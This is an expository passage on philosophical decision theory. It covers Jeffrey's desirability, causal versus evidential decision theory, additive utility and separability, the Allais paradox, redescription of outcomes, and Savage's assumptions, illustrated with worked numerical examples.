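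On Jeffrey's scale, we have to subtract 5.6 from every number in the painting example, so "painting" is worth −1.6. When the agent learns that there is a painting, the desirability of "painting" rises to 0, contrary to Invariance. The values of the two worlds with a painting also rise by 1.6, "painting, free of debt" from 4.4 to 6 and "painting, in debt" from −3.6 to −2, so the first is still better than the second by 8. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the order of the worlds does not change, and say that the variation is a feature of how the numbers represent the order.

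So the disagreement about Invariance is partly about where to put the zero. Invariance is true if we hold the utilities of worlds fixed, as in the painting example, and false if we measure all value from what the agent currently expects. Even Jeffrey wasn't clearly committed to one side. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, he and the philosopher James Joyce both accept, in their books on decision theory, a thesis that implies Invariance.

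Lewis argued for fixing the values of the most specific cases because each one already includes an answer to what is good. Our own opinions about goodness are therefore irrelevant when we evaluate such a case: "We just follow the built-in hypothesis." In his example, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. He would value this case highly, because pain is good in it, but give it negligible credence.

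Bradley and Stefánsson object that a case of this kind would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and they see no reason to believe that such self-referential propositions exist. They prefer a model in which each possibility is a pair, with one member for the ordinary facts and another for how good they are. In this model, "it will rain" has a companion proposition, "it would be good if it rained", but that proposition has no companion of its own. This is a good reply for people who want to keep Lewis's equation and use Jeffrey's scale, but it doesn't show that the utilities of worlds must change when an agent learns something. On a scale where they don't change, Lewis's argument still works.

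Hájek and Pettit avoid the problem in another way, by letting the set of worlds in which "A is good" is true vary with the agent's beliefs and desires so that the equation stays true. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, since for almost any desirability we can find some proposition with a matching credence. Hájek and Pettit reply that being easy doesn't disqualify the solution, and that several serious theories of ethics do make goodness depend on the person judging.

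Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless reject Lewis's equation, for a reason that doesn't depend on Invariance. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so on Lewis's equation the desirability of saving her is close to 1. But saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, and no credence can exceed 1. The equation fails because it accounts for how sure you are that something is good but not for how good it is.

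*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991) had already proposed a better equation, on which a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects goodness from it. To find how much she desires A, we sort the worlds by how good they are, multiply each level of goodness by her credence in that level given A, and add up the results. If her utilities match the goodness of worlds, this is Jeffrey's rule. Broome thinks that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept the equation. They would still disagree about what makes a world good, which Jeffrey's rule doesn't settle.

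### Learning that there is a painting and hanging one

Jeffrey treats acts as propositions that the agent can make true, and evaluates them by the same rule as any other proposition. Since "no painting" has a desirability of 6.67 and "painting" only 4, it seems that the agent should leave her wall bare. This is good advice if she would have to borrow money for the painting. But suppose that paintings and debts go together only because extravagant people tend to have both, that she isn't sure how extravagant she has been, and that hanging a painting would cost her nothing. Leaving the wall bare would then avoid a sign of debt but have no effect on whether she is in debt.

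Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper first published in 1981, calls this "managing the news". He admired Jeffrey's theory for its simplicity and elegance but thought that it gave the wrong answer in some peculiar cases, because it doesn't mention causes. If hanging a painting has no effect on her debts, the agent should use the same credence in being free of debt, 0.6, for both options:

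- Hanging a painting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- Not hanging one: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8

The painting is now better by 2, the same margin as in each debt condition. In general, Lewis divides the worlds by hypotheses about what does and does not depend on the agent's act. Here the two hypotheses are "I will be free of debt whatever I hang", with credence 0.6, and "I will be in debt whatever I hang", with credence 0.4. The value of an act is its average desirability under these hypotheses, weighted by her present credence in each.

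Other causal decision theorists replace P(w | A) in Jeffrey's rule with the probability that w would be the actual world if A were true. They take the dependence of probabilities on options to be "causal rather than merely evidential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes several kinds of independence that are easy to confuse. Painting and debt are logically independent, because all four combinations are possible. They are not probabilistically independent, because her credence in being free of debt is 0.6 overall but 0.25 given a painting. In this version of the story they are causally independent, because neither affects the other. Schwarz's own example is a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she will have more fun if she doesn't study. This is a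 bad argument unless she is sure that studying makes no difference to her chance of passing. According to Lewis, the similar argument for hanging the painting is good, because the painting makes no difference to the debt.

Evidential decision theorists, who defend Jeffrey's approach, disagree. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* summarizes the dispute as whether you should do your best to improve the world, as the causal theory holds, or give yourself good news about it, as the evidential theory holds.

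The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box, or take it together with a clear box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and you care only about money, with each dollar worth the same to you. You can expect $990,000 given that you take only the opaque box, and $11,000 given that you take both. But causal decision theorists take both, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both gets you $1,000 more.

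Evidential decision theorists reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, unlike those who take both, so it is strange to call the second group the rational one. The dispute about Newcomb's problem remains open, but this reply is weaker in the painting case, since few people would leave a free picture in the cupboard to avoid a hint that they might be in debt.

Many evidential decision theorists would agree about the painting, because people usually have other evidence about themselves. If the agent can already tell from her recent moods how extravagant she has been, hanging a picture gives her no further evidence about her debts. Then q and r are equal, and Jeffrey's rule also makes the painting better by exactly 2. The two theories still differ when the act itself provides further evidence.

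Hájek and Pettit explain that Lewis, despite criticising Jeffrey, kept Jeffrey's formula as a measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, and used the causal formula only to decide which acts to choose. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable, even for someone whose habit of taking both boxes makes it unlikely that she ever will. Other causal decision theorists disagree. According to the draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Byrne and Hájek argue that an act's desirability should match how choice-worthy it is.

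Lewis's division of labour seems useful for incomplete outcomes, because people have attitudes to many things they can't bring about. The agent can hope for good weather or dread a letter from the bank, and Jeffrey's rule measures these attitudes well. The causal formula is harder to apply to an outcome than to an act, because we have to say how the outcome would come about. She would value the painting at 6.8 if a friend gave it to her, but at 2 if she could only get one by borrowing and would then certainly be in debt. "There is a painting on the wall" doesn't specify which would happen, and someone who sets out to make it true may choose a way she never considered.

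Suppose a decorator asks the agent whether she wants a painting in her living room. She can truthfully answer both that she would be sorry to learn there will be one and that she would be happy for him to hang one. If he hears only the first answer, he will leave the wall bare, and her utility will be 2 lower than if he had hung the painting, whether or not she turns out to be in debt.

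## When can a combined outcome be valued from its parts?

Jeffrey's rule calculates the value of an incomplete outcome, called its desirability, from the utilities of worlds. The desirabilities of two outcomes don't determine the desirability of having both. To describe a person's values, we therefore can't use the more convenient method of asking what a painting and freedom from debt are each worth to her, then calculating the value of having both. "Painting" is worth 4 to the agent and "free of debt" is worth 8.33, but the two together are worth 10, which is neither the sum of 4 and 8.33 nor any average of them.

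Another agent has the same credences but gives the four groups of worlds the utilities 4, 4, 9.2 and 0. For him, too, "painting" is worth 4 and "free of debt" is worth 8.33, but the two together are worth only 4. So no formula can calculate the value of the combination correctly for both agents from the desirabilities of the two propositions, even if it also uses the agents' credences.

### Wanting both things without wanting each

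*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines an agent as wanting A if A is worth more to her than "not A". By this definition, the first agent wants "a painting and freedom from debt", the best of her four groups, but doesn't want a painting. Similarly, most people would want a broken leg with a billion pounds in compensation but don't want a broken leg.

Someone can also want each of two things without wanting both. Suppose either of two medicines would cure a patient, but taking both would poison her. Getting just one has utility 10, getting neither has 0, and getting both has −10. Her credence that she will get both is 0.01, and her credence in each of the other three cases is 0.33. Getting the first medicine is then worth about 9.4 to her and not getting it is worth 5, so she wants it. She wants the second for the same reason, but she doesn't want both. Disjunctions raise a similar problem,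 since she can want a cure without wanting "a cure or death" if death is much more likely than a cure.

### What an attribute contributes

People often compare options by adding up pros and cons, and this seems to work much better than adding desirabilities. Schwarz examines the practice with someone who is looking for a flat. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month, while flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. She scores them like this:

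| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

B wins. If she adds two more lines, one for the length of her commute and one for how late she can get up, and A scores +1 and B scores −1 on each, the totals become 0 for A and −2 for B, so A wins. The longer list is a mistake because it counts the location three times.

The items on such a list need to be independent in how they combine in her preferences. Logical independence isn't enough, since a good location doesn't logically guarantee a short commute, yet the two may not be independent in her preferences. Items can also be statistically related and still belong on the list, as location and cost do even though central flats tend to cost more.

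Schwarz uses "attributes" for the ways flats differ that matter to her, such as size, location and rent. (Strictly, they are attributes of worlds in which she lives in one flat or another.) He writes ⟨40 m², central, £500⟩ for any flat with those three features. If she cares about nothing else, the list specifies everything that matters to her. Her utility function is additive if each item has a number, called its subvalue, and the utility of a list is always the sum of its subvalues. For example, if the subvalues are 1 for 40 m², 2 for a central location and −1 for a rent of £500, the flat has utility 2. The subvalues already include the importance of each attribute, so separate weights are unnecessary.

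A subvalue differs from a desirability. The desirability of "200 m²" reflects how glad she would be to learn that she is going to live in a flat of that size, and it may be low because such a flat is probably expensive or far from the centre. The subvalue of "200 m²" may still be high, because it measures what the size contributes when location and cost stay the same, and it doesn't depend on what she believes.

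Subvalue and desirability can differ widely, as the example of the agent with the painting shows. If "painting" has a subvalue of 2, "free of debt" has a subvalue of 8, and their opposites have 0, the sums are 10, 2, 8 and 0, which are the utilities of her four groups. By subvalue, a painting is better than no painting by 2, but by desirability it is worse by 2.67, because it is a sign of debt. Her subvalues do let someone else calculate the value of a combination from its parts, and they stay the same when she looks at her accounts.

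### Weak and strong separability

Subvalues exist only if an agent's preferences have the right structure. Her preferences are weakly separable if, whenever two lists differ in a single attribute, her preference between them doesn't depend on the values of the other attributes. For example, if she prefers a rent of £400 to one of £500 for a small central flat, she must also prefer it for a large suburban one. She need not prefer every cheaper flat, since she would surely rather pay £500 for 60 m² than £499 for 5 m².

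One of Schwarz's exercises describes preferences that fail this condition. You care only about how much pleasure you and three friends have, and you want everyone to have the same amount. You prefer ⟨2, 2, 2, 2⟩ to ⟨2, 2, 2, 8⟩, and ⟨8, 8, 8, 8⟩ to ⟨8, 8, 8, 2⟩. Whether 2 or 8 is better for the last friend depends on what the others have.

Strong separability extends the condition to lists that differ in several attributes at once. The ranking of such lists must not depend on the attributes they share. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers a central 50 m² flat to a 40 m² flat at the beach if both cost £500, but has the opposite preference if both cost £400. These preferences violate strong separability. They can still be weakly separable, as they are if she has the following utilities:

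| | £500 a month | £400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m², central | 0 | 10 |
| 40 m², beach | 1 | 12 |
| 50 m², central | 2 | 11 |
| 50 m², beach | 3 | 13 |

When only one attribute changes, she always prefers the larger flat, the beach and the lower rent. But no subvalues can represent her ranking. When two flats have the same rent, its subvalue cancels out. Her preference at £500 would therefore require the subvalues of 50 m² and "central" to add up to more than those of 40 m² and "beach", while her preference at £400 would require them to add up to less.

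In *Separability*, the philosopher Paul Weirich (2015) also requires the agent's ranking of wholes to agree with her ranking of the parts on their own. A diner may prefer less pepper to more when she tastes it alone, but prefer two dashes to one on any salad she might order. Her preference for more pepper is the same for every salad, but someone who inferred it from how she ranks pepper alone would get it backwards.

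He also distinguishes separability from compositionality, the condition that the utility of a whole is some function of the utilities of its parts. If each part is separable from the others, utility is compositional, but the converse is false. In his example, the utility of wealth and security together depends only on the utility of each. More wealth is better for someone with good security, but a little more may make things worse for a rich person with poor security, by attracting publicity and kidnappers. A rule for combining the two utilities still exists, but applying it to wealth requires knowing the level of security.

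### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu (2013) proved when strong separability guarantees additive utility in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960. He derived this result and two others from a single theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane. For example, with two attributes, we can plot one on each axis and draw a curve through all the combinations that are equally good. Utility is additive if we can stretch or squeeze the axes until all such curves become parallel straight lines, which form the third family alongside the horizontal and vertical lines.

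The theorem for several attributes assumes that the agent's preferences are complete (she can compare any two lists) and transitive. At least three attributes must matter to her. Each attribute must have a connected domain (one without gaps), as rent does if it can take every value between £400 and £800. Her preferences must also be continuous, so that if she prefers one list to another, she still prefers it after any small enough change to either. Under these conditions, her preferences have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable.

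With only two attributes, strong separability is the same as weak separability and isn't enough for additivity. Additivity also requires double cancellation, which means that if ⟨A₁, B₁⟩ is at least as good as ⟨A₂, B₂⟩, and ⟨A₂, B₃⟩ is at least as good as ⟨A₃, B₁⟩, then ⟨A₁, B₃⟩ must be at least as good as ⟨A₃, B₂⟩. If the first two comparisons are written as inequalities between sums of subvalues and added together, the subvalues of A₂ and B₁ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third comparison.

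Gaps cause trouble even when there are many attributes. Suppose a tenant gives flats 3.9 points for a garden, 0.9 for a bath, 2 for a lift, 2.9 for a balcony and 6 for a sea view. She ranks all 32 combinations by their total, with one exception. A lift and a sea view (8 points) should beat a garden, a bath and a balcony (7.7 points), but she prefers the garden, bath and balcony. No other combination scores between 7.7 and 8, so her ranking is still transitive. It is also still strongly separable, because these two flats differ in all five features and so have nothing in common on which the preference could wrongly depend. She now has these four preferences:

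- a garden over a bath and a balcony (3.9 to 3.8)
- a lift and a balcony over a garden and a bath (4.9 to 4.8)
- a bath and a sea view over a garden and a balcony (6.9 to 6.8)
- a garden, a bath and a balcony over a lift and a sea view (the exception)

Across the four lines, each feature appears as often on the preferred side as on the other, so the two sides have the same total whatever subvalues we assign. But to fit her ranking, the preferred side would need a larger total in every line, and therefore a larger total overall. So no subvalues fit her ranking, even though it is strongly separable.

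With finitely many combinations, additivity requires further cancellation conditions that rule out every set of preferences of this kind, whatever its size. Additivity can also fail when only some attributes vary richly enough. Gonzales gives an example in which only two do, and the preferences satisfy an independence axiom but violate a condition necessary for additivity. These results matter for describing values because many things people care about, such as being married or having a vote, do not come in continuous amounts.

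Mathematicians have also looked for less demanding assumptions than Debreu's. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) generalises Debreu's theorem but argues that an algebraic approach, which relies on solvability, is preferable. Solvability means, roughly, that if one value of an attribute makes a flat better than some target and another makes it worse, a value in between must make it exactly as good.

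### The gamble test

If the attributes vary finely enough, an additive utility function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. Schwarz notes that this can give meaning to the size of differences between utilities without mentioning gambles. But the expected utility rule requires utilities that predict choices between gambles, and these may differ from the additive utilities.

Schwarz considers an agent who cares only about her wealth w and her height h, and whose preferences can be represented by w × h. Her preferences also have an additive representation, because the logarithm of w × h is log w + log h, and taking logarithms preserves the order. Suppose, though, that she chooses between gambles by maximising the expected value of w × h. A fair coin toss that gives her £100 and a height of 2 metres on heads, or £50 and 1 metre on tails, has expected utility (200 + 50)/2 =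 125. A toss that gives her £100 and 1 metre, or £50 and 2 metres, has expected utility 100. She prefers the first gamble, although both offer the same chances of each amount of money and of each height. If her utility were the sum of a subvalue for wealth and a subvalue for height, she would be indifferent.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn turned this observation into a test. An agent's utility, on the scale that gambles define, is additive if and only if she is indifferent between any two gambles that give every value of every single attribute the same probability. The agent with the painting passes. Offer her an even gamble between the first and fourth groups of worlds, and another between the second and third. Each gives her a one-half chance of a painting and a one-half chance of being free of debt, and they differ only in which goes with which:

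- Painting and free of debt, or neither: (10 + 0)/2 = 5
- Painting and in debt, or no painting and free of debt: (2 + 8)/2 = 5

Now suppose a painting on the wall embarrasses her when she owes money, so "painting, in debt" has utility −1 instead of 2. The first gamble is still worth 5, but the second is worth only 3.5. A painting now adds 2 utility if she is free of debt and subtracts 1 if she is in debt, so "painting" has no single subvalue.

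Preferences can also be separable and still fail the test. If "painting, in debt" has utility 1, she prefers having the painting whether or not she is in debt, so her preferences are separable, but the gambles are worth 5 and 4.5. Weirich describes a similar case with baskets of fruit, in which more apples are always better but each extra apple adds less if the basket already holds many bananas. He considers only the order of options, because that is enough for choosing between baskets. It isn't enough for choosing under uncertainty, which almost anyone who acts on another person's values has to do.

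### How many numbers it takes

Schwarz asks how many numbers we would need to store the utilities of an agent who ultimately cares about ten logically independent yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, and in general each needs its own number. If her utility is additive, eleven numbers are enough, one for the combination in which every answer is "no" and one for the difference that each "yes" makes. (We can set the first number to 0, since the zero point is arbitrary.) With twenty questions, additivity reduces the count from 1,048,576 to 21.

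The multiplicative form of utility lies between these extremes. Each "yes" multiplies a quantity by a fixed positive factor instead of adding a fixed amount to it. This form applies when the agent's preferences between gambles on some attributes never depend on the values of the rest, though the strength of those preferences does. For example, good health might double the value of everything else in a life. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the form needs twelve numbers: ten factors, a starting quantity, and a constant to add at the end. The wealth and height example is also multiplicative, and Weirich points out that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. But taking logarithms preserves only the ranking of sure outcomes, as the coins showed.

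Another approach is to add up values for small groups of attributes, which may overlap. Schwarz's example of someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not every day, fits this form. Suppose each evening with wine adds 2 to the value of a week, and each pair of consecutive evenings with wine subtracts 3. Wine on the second, fourth and fifth evenings is then worth 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, on the second, fourth and sixth 6, and on every evening 14 − 18 = −4. The value of a glass on Thursday depends on Wednesday and Friday but not on Monday. These two numbers determine the value of all 128 possible weeks.

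If ten attributes form a chain in this way, each interacting only with its neighbours, nine tables with four entries each describe the whole utility function. Only 20 of these 36 entries are independent. Conditional preference networks apply a similar idea to rankings without numbers. All these forms save effort only if one knows which attributes interact.

### Should rational values be separable?

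Holists about value follow Moore in thinking that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts, so they would not expect rational values to be separable. Kant, for example, supposedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but bad in a vicious one, so the value it adds would depend on the person's character.

Schwarz disagrees in *Is value additive?*, defending additivity for what an agent ultimately cares about. He likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once because he can't focus on either. Being able to focus is therefore another thing he cares about. He thinks that if riding and music were all that mattered to him, he would have to want both. He treats the Kantian case the same way, where he says the missing item is whether people get what they deserve.

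In the Kantian case, suppose a virtuous and happy person has value 10, a virtuous and unhappy one 6, a vicious and unhappy one 4, and a vicious and happy one 0. No subvalues for virtue and happiness add up to these values, because happiness adds 4 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 4 if the person is vicious. But if we replace happiness with desert (getting what one deserves), subvalues of 6 for virtue and 4 for desert give the correct sum in all four cases.

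A holist can object that "getting what one deserves" is defined here by virtue and happiness, so it is still a combination of the two. That is true, but the new description may still be right, since someone may really care about desert. The objection does show that additivity depends on how we divide worlds into attributes, and some values are not additive under any division into two attributes. Suppose that only virtue together with happiness has any value, so that the four cases are worth 10, 0, 0 and 0. However we arrange them in a two-by-two table, additivity requires both diagonals to have the same total, but one totals 10 and the other 0. The only remedy is to treat "virtuous and happy" as an attribute in its own right.

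Schwarz accepts this consequence, saying that if all else fails, we can treat the complete combinations as the only ultimate bearers of value. He therefore sees additivity as a constraint on how to think about value, not a substantive claim. On this view, if swapping one component for another sometimes improves things and sometimes makes them worse, we should conclude that our list of what matters is incomplete.

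Even with the right list, the theorems may not apply. A reader of Schwarz's post points out that the happiness of deserving people might always matter more than that of undeserving people. The possible values would then form two groups with nothing between them, and solvability would be false. The reader suggests that embedding the values in a larger structure might fill the gap, and Schwarz agrees that the problem may not be serious.

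Weirich takes utilities to be strengths of desire, and he wants to show that these strengths add up. Proving that some additive function fits an agent's ranking doesn't show this, and he thinks the theorems' assumptions are not true in general. He argues instead that the reasons for basic desires are independent of each other, so if an agent's basic desire for health outweighs her basic desire for wisdom, it does so whatever other basic desires come true. This fits health and wisdom well, but a holist will deny that all reasons are independent, so the disagreement mostly moves from values to reasons.

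Weirich (2015), in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, defends a weaker claim with a different argument. He divides the world that would result from an option into the option's consequences and everything else. An ideal agent who is indifferent between the consequences of two options, considered in themselves, should also be indifferent between the resulting worlds. An agent comparing her own options can therefore leave out whatever they have in common. But this doesn't imply that the consequences themselves divide into separable attributes.

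Schwarz's advice to complete the list seems sensible, but a complete list can be long. For the agent who is embarrassed by a painting while she is in debt, we can make utility additive again by adding a third item, "a painting while in debt", with subvalue −3. Her painting still contributes 2, so "painting, in debt" gets 2 − 3 = −1, as it should. The description now needs four numbers, including the 0 for having neither, which is as many as there are groups of worlds. In the same way, we can write any utility function for ten yes-or-no attributes as a sum, but the sum may have 1,024 terms.

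Whether eleven numbers are enough for a particular person therefore depends on her preferences, and rationality alone does not settle it. One could give her the gamble test for each of the 45 pairs of attributes, keeping the other eight answers at "no". These tests could still miss an effect that appears only when three attributes are all present.

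## Which differences between outcomes may count?

Someone whose preferences don't fit any sum of pros and cons may, on Schwarz's view, have left an item off her list. Philosophers often make a similar suggestion about people whose choices between gambles don't fit the expected utility rule: perhaps the outcomes lack a detail that these people care about. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and four lotteries pay out like this:

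| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

You choose first between L₁ and L₂, then between L₃ and L₄. Many people prefer L₂ and L₃. In the first choice they would rather have $2,400 for certain than run a 1% risk of getting nothing. In the second they will probably get nothing anyway, so they accept an extra 1% risk for a slightly bigger prize.

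Both preferences seem sensible, but no utilities for the three sums of money fit them both. Let $0 have utility 0, which we can do because the zero point is arbitrary, and multiply all the expected utilities by 100 to remove the fractions. Preferring L₂ to L₁ then requires

100 · u($2,400) > 33 · u($2,500) + 66 · u($2,400),

which simplifies to 34 · u($2,400) > 33 · u($2,500). Preferring L₃ to L₄ requires exactly the opposite, 33 · u($2,500) > 34 · u($2,400).

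The preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under the axiom, if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B, whatever C is. A part that two lotteries share therefore shouldn't affect the choice between them. In each of Allais's choices, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery you take. If you cover that column, L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ to L₄. Savage's sure-thing principle imposes the same requirement on acts, and both resemble strong separability, with tickets in place of attributes.

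Savage thought that people with Allais's preferences were making an error of judgement, and Jeffrey agreed. But Allais meant his example as an argument about "the rational man", not the real one, as Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox*.

### Losing after giving up a sure prize

A person who takes L₁ and draws ticket 1 wins nothing when she could have had $2,400 for certain. If she minds this, "nothing" and "nothing, after giving up a sure prize" are different outcomes for her, and the second belongs in the top left cell of the table. L₁ and L₃ then differ even when we cover the last column, so independence no longer links the two choices.

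Suppose her utilities are 0 for nothing, 100 for $2,400 and 104 for $2,500. L₃ has an expected utility of 0.33 × 104 = 34.32 and L₄ has 34, so she prefers L₃. If winning nothing after giving up a sure prize has utility −40, L₁ has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−40) + 0.33 × 104 + 0.66 × 100 = 99.92. L₂ has 100, so she prefers L₂ to L₁. She would have the same preferences if that outcome had any other utility below −32.

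However, not every added detail makes Allais's preferences consistent with the theory. Suppose she minds every loss in which the other lottery would have paid her. Losing on ticket 1 is then worse in L₃ too, because L₄ pays $2,400 on that ticket. If that loss has utility −40, the expected utility of L₃ falls to 33.92, she should prefer L₄, and Allais's preferences violate the theory again. To avoid this, she must care specifically about having turned down a certainty, or about a feeling that only this kind of loss produces. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, mention a reason the feelings might differ. Someone who loses with L₃ thinks she would probably have got nothing from L₄ either, and L₄ does pay nothing on 66 of the 67 losing tickets.

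Lara Buchak's explanation changes the expected utility rule instead of redescribing the outcomes. In her theory, $0 has the same utility in every lottery, but how much it contributes to a lottery's value depends on the other possible outcomes. A separate function represents how willing the agent is to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good.

Redescription has many uses outside gambling. In *Utility*, Emily won't pay £70 for a concert ticket, buys one from a neighbour for £50, and then refuses to sell it for £70. If we describe outcomes only in terms of tickets and money, she seems to value the ticket at both less and more than £70. But by the time she gets the offer, she has made plans and is looking forward to the concert, so giving up the ticket is worse for her than never having had one.

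### Does redescription make the theory empty?

A method that can rescue any preferences may be too powerful. Broome's example is Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences go round in a circle, which violates transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when he could be climbing a mountain, but not when he could be in Rome. With two ways of staying at home, his ranking is a straight line:

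home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Broome asks where drawing finer distinctions between outcomes will end. If we label every outcome with the alternative that the person turned down, each labelled outcome appears in only one choice between two options. Transitivity works by connecting choices that have an outcome in common, so it would no longer rule out any pattern of choices. Similar labelling would also make independence ineffective.

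Broome proposed two remedies in *Weighing Goods* (1991). The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding a cowardly appearance is no reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, the two count as one outcome, and Maurice is irrational after all. Under the second remedy, Maurice may distinguish the two but must be indifferent between them unless he has a good reason to prefer one. If he has none, his ranking breaks this requirement, because it places Rome and mountaineering between them.

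Both remedies require a judgement about which desires are reasonable. Broome used this against the moderate followers of Hume, who count any desires as rational if they are consistent. He argued that they can't accept either remedy, and that without one, consistency puts no limits on a person's preferences between options she might actually face.

Philip Pettit thinks decision theory needs outside help for another reason. People want outcomes because of their properties, and an outcome can have both attractive and unattractive ones. In Mamou's illustration, John would like to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. According to Pettit, the theory takes attitudes to outcomes as given and can't determine which outcomes are the same. He thinks it needs a principle from our everyday understanding of people, and that this principle should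 refer to properties. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but finds no real support for the claim that everyday psychology must complete it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have since developed a framework in which properties explain preferences. It separates the properties of an option itself from those that depend on the context, so we can say explicitly which count as legitimate reasons.

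James Dreier tries to defend the moderate Humean with a test. Maurice can never face a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative is Rome", but he can say which he would prefer. If he prefers the latter, that supports his claim that the alternative matters to him. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or doesn't care how his choice relates to the alternative, his preferences are irrational. The test therefore depends only on what Maurice cares about, not on whether he ought to care about it.

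Mamou objects by describing a second character, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing and she loves Rome, but being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. So for her the outcome that changes with the alternative is Rome, not home. She may well prefer mountaineering to every way of staying at home, and would then fail Dreier's test, though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but Mamou thinks that checking every such possibility would demand too much of people. Three options give six labelled outcomes and 15 comparisons between them, only three of which are choices that anyone could face. Having to check them all is a problem for a general definition of rationality, but it matters less if we are only checking one person's explanation, because we can tell from the explanation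 which question to ask.

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz rejects all substantive limits on how finely we may divide outcomes. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's first rule, her utility function must give x and y the same utility, so she violates the expected utility rule by paying. Schwarz replies that her desire is at fault, not her act, as in his example of the abusive relationship.

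He accepts that any behaviour can fit the theory, since we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. This doesn't make the theory useless, because many respectable scientific theories can only be tested together with other assumptions. We often have good evidence about what people want and believe. Players at a world chess championship, for example, want to win and know where the pieces are. If one of them knowingly gave away her queen for nothing, we would have good reason to think she had violated the expected utility rule.

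Some critics also object to redescription as a scientific method. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how well it handles Allais's paradox and other well-known cases, and complain that it is ad hoc. Schwarz replies that every version of the theory has to say what an outcome is, and that "a complete world" is a systematic answer. He adds that sums of money have no special claim to be the correct description. He thinks much of the disagreement is verbal, because economists want to predict how people buy goods, and a utility function over goods may serve them better. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call it "utterly unpractical" to model regret by redescription, and Schwarz accepts that they may be right for some applications.

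If the aim is to state what a particular person values, Schwarz's position seems the best of these, because Broome's first rule would leave out her unreasonable desires. But if outcomes can be redescribed freely, her choices alone can't show which detail matters to her. For example, regret, a taste for certainty and Buchak's attitude to risk all explain Allais's two choices equally well.

### Acts that nobody could perform

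Detailed outcomes create another problem in Savage's theory. Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. The shopper choosing between lemonade and cocoa has two states, hot and cold, and four outcomes, such as "lemonade in hot weather", so she must rank 4² = 16 functions. Only four of them put each outcome in the right weather. One of the other twelve gives her "lemonade in hot weather" in both hot and cold weather. With a third kind of weather, there are six outcomes and 6³ = 216 functions, of which only eight make sense. State neutrality is plausible only for detailed outcomes, but adding detail makes the rectangular field assumption less plausible.

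Savage needs these strange acts because he derives credences from preferences between bets. An agent who would rather receive a good outcome if it is hot than if it is cold must think heat more likely. To compare the two bets, she has to consider the same outcome in both kinds of weather. Savage also ranks outcomes by ranking constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, so each outcome needs a constant act.

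Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, show how much this requires of the agent. In Savage's omelette example, a constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. A traveller whose flight may be cancelled has to evaluate arriving by plane in the state where the flight is cancelled. People can imagine such miracles, but Savage's agent must also rank them alongside her real options.

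Dreier argues that the problem is not so important. His test for Maurice also relies on choices that can't arise, so anyone who finds the test useful has some reason to agree. But Maurice could stay at home when the alternative is Rome, and he could go mountaineering, although he could never choose between these two options. "Lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold is a contradiction, so the shopper has nothing to imagine.

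Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, provided the agent isn't indifferent between them. Each other outcome only has to be feasible, meaning that some act yields it in an event the agent doesn't rule out. The result covers acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu consider enough for any realistic decision.

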